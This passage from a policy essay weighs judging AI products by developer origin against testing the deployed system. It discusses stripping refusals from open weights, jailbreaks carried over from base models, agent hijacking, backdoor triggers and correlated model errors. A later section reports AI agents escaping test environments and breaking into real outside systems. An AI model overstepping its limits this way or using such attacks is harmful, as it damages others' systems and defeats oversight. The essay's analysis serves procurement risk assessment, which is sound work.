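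Filters also belong to the service. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests, to test whether models were avoiding a sensitive subject or refusing to help with propaganda. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like other political topics. Some refusals came from a provider's filter rather than the model. A buyer who moved the same weights to another host would lose that filter but keep any limits the developer had trained into them.

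Safeguards are easier to lose. CAISI points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can edit the weights to suppress its refusals, so its scores for GLM-5.2 apply only to copies without such edits. Ordinary retraining can also weaken refusals, even when the integrator only wanted a better legal assistant. The base model's weak points may remain after retraining, so CaseReader could inherit Heron's weaknesses without its safeguards. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes how attackers could study a public base model and then write jailbreaks that work on its retrained versions.

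With agents, much of the danger is in the software around the model. According to OpenAI, CAISI combined conventional software flaws in one of the company's agent products with a hijacking attack in a test. The attack succeeded about half the time and could let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. A buyer could not have discovered the problem from OpenAI's place on an approval list or by testing the model alone.

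### Three brands and one mistake

An agency that worries about errors might buy three products and compare their answers. If all three contain Heron and Heron has learned an outdated rule about widows' pensions, the products will probably give the same wrong answer, and the agency will be more confident in it than if it had used only one product.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. In a set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often.

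In the smaller set, when Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the AI company Writer, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related. This level of agreement doesn't prove that they were, but two Llama models with a known relationship agreed only 97% of the time. A buyer comparing vendor names would have treated the Google and Writer models as independent.

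Choosing different developers is of limited help, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, whoever trains them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always rose and fell together. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters cuts the squared error by two thirds if their errors are unrelated, but by only about 15% if the correlation is 0.77. In earlier research, the correlation between human forecasters' errors was usually 0.1 to 0.3.

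When products make the same errors, people they wrongly reject may have no alternative. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Good recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too, because they were unsuitable. But if one model wrongly judges a pensioner ineligible, several agencies could reject that person for the same reason while believing they use different products.

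Products can also stop working at the same time. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. Their developers are competitors with separate models, but an agency that kept one product as a backup for the other could have lost both. Governments can cause the same problem. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions that US officials allowed a limited return of Anthropic's Mythos models after earlier restrictions. Such a restriction can affect every product that depends on the model, under any brand. An agency with its own copy of an open-weight model would be much safer from this risk, even if it trusted the developer less.

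### American models that broke into real systems

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model library. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models.

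All four companies are American and would pass almost any test of origin, so the incidents are good evidence that an acceptable developer can produce a model that does harm in the wrong set-up. But they are weak evidence about the products that agencies buy, because the developers were testing hacking skills, and a pensions assistant would have different tools and instructions. They also can't show whether American models are more or less dangerous than Chinese ones, because a developer that runs many tests and publishes its accidents will look worse than one that does neither.

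The government has since asked for closer checks on the developers themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), so the companies could hire their auditors a month before those standards are settled.

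An audit of this kind can be useful for risks that the developer controls in all its products. An auditor could find out who can change the weights, whether the developer isolates its tests from the internet, and how it decides a model is ready for release. An outsider who only sends questions to a finished product could not learn any of this. But an audit of Larkfield would not cover CaseReader's settings. The accord's six signatories also don't include the Chinese developers whose weights may be inside other American products.

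### The case for judging by origin

People who favour origin as the test argue that testing cannot rule out hidden control. A secret trigger could be any phrase, date or length of text, and the agency's tests would include it only by luck. Whoever planted it can choose something testers would never think of and wait years to use it, so even a thousand good results would barely reduce the chance that a trigger exists. If the harm could be disastrous, an average failure rate is the wrong measure, and it is reasonable to ask who had the opportunity to plant a trigger and which government could have ordered it.

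Origin also has practical advantages as a criterion. An agency can decide about a developer once instead of testing hundreds of products. The base model of a particular version never changes, whereas a test result may be out of date after the next update. A developer that answers to a hostile government could also come under pressure later, so a clean model today doesn't guarantee that the next version will be clean.

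This argument is sound, but it separates foreign developers from American ones less clearly than its supporters suggest. A developer's origin is evidence about who might want to misuse its model, but it can't establish that nobody has. An American employee could plant a trigger, or a foreign spy could do it without the company's knowledge. SolarWinds was an American vendor in good standing when it signed and distributed an update containing a back door. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic also shows how broadly an argument based on a developer's control can apply, since every major developer trains its models to refuse something.

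Careful configuration limits the ways hidden control of a model can do damage, but it doesn't remove the danger. A copy of a foreign model on a server with no outside connection can't send files to its developer, no matter what phrase it reads. It could still falsify a summary, or write code with a flaw that an attacker uses later, much as the model in Bulut's experiment did.

### The case for testing the deployed system

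The opposing view is that an agency should test the product it will use, with its own files, filters, tools and permissions. Many failures depend on details the developer's name doesn't reveal, such as the inference engine, a missing filter or software that lets an agent into the user's accounts. Under a rule about origin, an agency would approve a badly configured American agent and reject a carefully isolated copy of GLM-5.2. Even after its findings about DeepSeek, CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding assistant where people will use it, and warns against relying on general benchmarks.

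Supporters sometimes go further and claim that screening by origin misses most failures. They may be right, but nobody seems to have counted the failures of government AI products by cause. The laboratory studies can't settle the question, because the researchers chose which causes to vary. The choice of model can also make an enormous difference, as in CAISI's results of 94% and 8%.

Testing every deployed system would cost a lot more than searching a list. FedRAMP's assessors already examine the security of cloud services, but somebody would have to add tests of the model's behaviour and repeat them when the model changed. Small agencies could share results if they used the same product with the same settings, but it wouldn't be safe to apply one product's results to another just because both contained the same model.

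Which side is right depends on the risk. The table separates ordinary bias from secret triggers because a test can find ordinary bias much more easily than a secret trigger.

| Risk | Does origin help? | Does testing the deployed system help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching a foreign state | Yes, but the host's origin matters more than the developer's | Partly; logs show where requests go, but not who can demand the files later |
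| Secret triggers in the weights | Yes, as a guide to motive | Rarely, unless a test happens to include the trigger |
| Ordinary bias in the weights | Somewhat | Yes, if the agency uses its own tasks and languages |
| Weak safeguards | Somewhat | Yes |
| Unsafe configuration and tools | Hardly | Yes |
| Unannounced changes | Hardly | Only if the agency repeats the test or checks a hash |
| Loss of supply | Yes; it shows whose laws could cut the product off | Hardly |
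| Many products failing together | Yes, if the agency knows the base models and hosts | Yes, if it gives several products the same cases and compares their mistakes |

Origin deserves the most weight where a secret trigger could do great damage that nobody could contain. The pensions agency can limit the damage from a trigger in CaseReader by keeping the product away from email and the internet and having staff check its summaries against the files. A trigger in CodeReader, the coding assistant, would be harder to contain, because the programs CodeReader writes would keep running in other systems after the agency switched CodeReader off.
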